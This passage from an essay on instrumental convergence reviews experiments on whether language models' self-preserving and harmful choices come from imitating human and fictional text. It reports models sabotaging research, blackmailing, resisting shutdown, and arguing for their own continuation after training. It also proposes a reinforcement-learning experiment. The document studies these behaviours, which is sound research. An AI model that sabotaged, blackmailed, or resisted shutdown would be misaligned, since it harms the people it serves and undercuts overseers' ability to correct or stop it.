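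In a test where an AI can sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The name doesn't affect whether sabotage would help, so reasoning about usefulness can't explain the gap. Researchers also trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character it wants Claude to have. The combined training cut the model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

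The result with the stories is weaker evidence about where the plan came from than it looks. Stories about honest AIs could suppress a plan that the model had worked out for itself, so their effect doesn't show that the model got the plan from stories about dishonest AIs. The experiment with names is more informative because it changes the character but keeps the incentives the same.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a general account that would explain the effect of the name. On this account, a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, drawn from real people and fiction, and post-training selects and refines one of them to be the assistant. If so, a model's apparent motives belong largely to that character, and most of the available characters are human or invented by humans.

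Imitation can also look like reasoning. An office worker who takes money from another team's budget usually does so when money is short, and has no reason to if the transfer would achieve nothing. A model imitating that worker would also take the useful shortcut and ignore the useless one. The comparison by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues is therefore evidence against imitation of a robot obsessed with survival, but not against imitation of a sensible person.

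### Changing the training text

The direct way to test for imitation is to change the text a model is trained on. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a small language model (6.9 billion parameters) that differed in what their pretraining text contained about AI. One version was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, replacing about 9% of the documents. The remaining two were trained on ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for one version and well for the other.

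The researchers then gave each model thousands of short dilemmas with two possible actions. The bad action always served a common instrumental goal, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. The artificial documents covered situations like those in only some of the dilemmas.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, situations covered | Bad choices, situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
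| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Resisting shutdown was equally useful in every row, so usefulness can't explain the differences between rows. The filtered version is the best evidence about where the behaviour comes from, because the researchers removed a suspected cause instead of adding a remedy. This eliminated about a third of the bad choices in the first column and nearly half in the second.

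The other bad choices could have several causes. The filtered text still contained a vast amount about people who cling to life, money and office. These models were also weak reasoners, and a model that picked at random would make the bad choice 50% of the time, so even the 51% in the third row could come from a model with no preference. The low figures in the last row are much harder to explain by chance.

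The differences partly survived post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still made the bad choice in 34% of the covered dilemmas, compared with 9% for the model that had read about well-behaved AIs. But the model that had read extra stories about bad AIs ended up better behaved than the ordinary one, so models do not simply copy whatever they read most about. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to identify and discourage.

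Developers can also deliberately instill self-preservation through later training on examples. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on answers that treated the model's continued operation as worth protecting. The researchers tested them in 36 new scenarios involving shutdown, replacement and similar threats. In one, a model working on a university help desk argued for its own continuation while the university was moving its accounts, though it did not refuse orders or deceive anyone. The training can explain this behavior without assuming that the model discovered the value of survival by thinking about its goals.

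### What inherited motives would change

If language models absorb human motives from human text, they can't provide independent evidence for convergence, which is the same problem as with the twenty societies. Suppose the probability of observing a self-protective language model is 0.8 if general pursuit is true. If models inherited nothing from people, the probability under the shared drives hypothesis might be only 0.2, giving a likelihood ratio of 4. If inheritance raises the 0.2 to 0.7, the ratio drops to about 1.1, which is hardly better than adding another human society.

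Good behavior by models in a test is weak evidence against convergence for a similar reason. Models also learn from a great deal of writing that praises obedience and self-sacrifice, and developers train assistants to accept correction. When Claude Opus 4.6 declined every shortcut, its behavior was evidence about that model and the people who trained it. An agent with arbitrary goals would not have learned from that writing or been trained to accept correction.

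A model trained on the human record may have acquired something like the drives behind it, as Heylighen's remark about absorbed values also suggests. This makes human history more relevant to how the AIs that people are actually building will behave. To predict how such a model would act when it had a rival and a deadline, one could reasonably start with how people have acted. But this is an inference from humans to models that imitate them, a much smaller step than from humans to all possible agents, so it doesn't support the claim about arbitrary goals.

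Even inferences from human history to language models need care, because the models' training text includes both the Franciscan Rule and Stalin's speeches, and training can bring out either sort of character. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, changing about 1% of the training text reduced the rate of bad choices from 45% to 9%. No government has changed its citizens' attitude to survival that quickly. History may therefore be a fair guide to the kinds of behaviour a model could produce but a poor guide to how often it will produce them. It may also become less useful if developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which can reward strategies that no human has written about.

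### A cleaner experiment

A better test would combine features that so far exist only in separate experiments. The hide-and-seek agents learned without human text, but they had only two goals. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues made a tempting means useless, but they used models trained on much of what people have written. Neither experiment included a wide range of final goals.

Suppose researchers build a simulated world with movable objects, a limited supply of energy, an engine that agents can assemble, and an off switch that sometimes threatens to stop them. They could then proceed as follows:

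1. Train each agent from scratch by reinforcement learning, with no human text or demonstrations.
2. Give different agents very different goals. One might want as many blocks as possible in a corner and another exactly three. Others might want a pond to stay still, a lamp to be lit at one particular moment, or themselves to be switched off early.
3. Never reward an agent for building the engine, storing energy or blocking the switch, unless that happens to be its assigned goal.
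4. Run every goal in two versions of the world that look alike. In one the engine moves things faster, and in the other it runs but moves nothing. The same can be done for energy, by making the supply unlimited, and for the switch, by having the agent's work continue without it.
5. Give some agents no rivals.

The agents would need training in both versions, or some way to inspect the engine first. Otherwise an agent might build a useless engine because it couldn't tell that the engine was useless. The important figure is how much more often agents pursue a means when it helps than when it doesn't.

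| Engine useful | Engine useless | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents build it | Few do | Pursuit follows usefulness across these goals |
| Most agents build it | Most do | Something in the training favours building, whatever it achieves |
| Few agents build it | Few do | The engine costs too much, or agents fail to see its use |

The second row is a real possibility because many training methods reward agents for exploring, and a bonus for novelty could make every agent tinker with engines. The training method would then be a shared cause, as evolution is for humans, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment with different training methods.

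Experiments on artificial agents would also have to avoid counting similar goals as independent evidence. Suppose an experiment tests 500 goals in ten families of 50, and results have a correlation of 0.2 within a family and none between families. By the formula for effective sample size, each family counts as 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.2), or about 4.6 independent goals, so all 500 count as about 46. Adding 50 goals from a new family would therefore provide more information than adding 50 to an existing family, such as variations on stacking blocks.

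Even a clear result in the first row could reflect habit, since thousands of rounds of reward might teach an agent to build engines without understanding why. To test for reasoning, researchers could train agents to handle many goals, then give them a new goal and a new means, such as a bridge in a world that had never had one. An agent that quickly built the bridge when it led somewhere useful, but not when it led nowhere, would be doing roughly what Bostrom describes.

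The results would still depend on which goals the researchers included. Engines will be popular if half the assigned goals are to make as much of something as possible, but not if half are to leave things alone. Researchers could at least publish the results for each family of goals separately, so that readers could apply their own weights.

The harder limitation is the agents' ability. An agent that learns everything by trial and error needs a small world, where the designers largely decide what is useful. Language models can handle much richer settings, but that ability comes from the text they were trained on. A compromise would be to extend the method of Tice and colleagues and remove writing about human fear and ambition, as well as writing about AI, from the training text. That would mean discarding most novels, most history and much of the news, and it isn't clear how much a model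 could learn from what was left.
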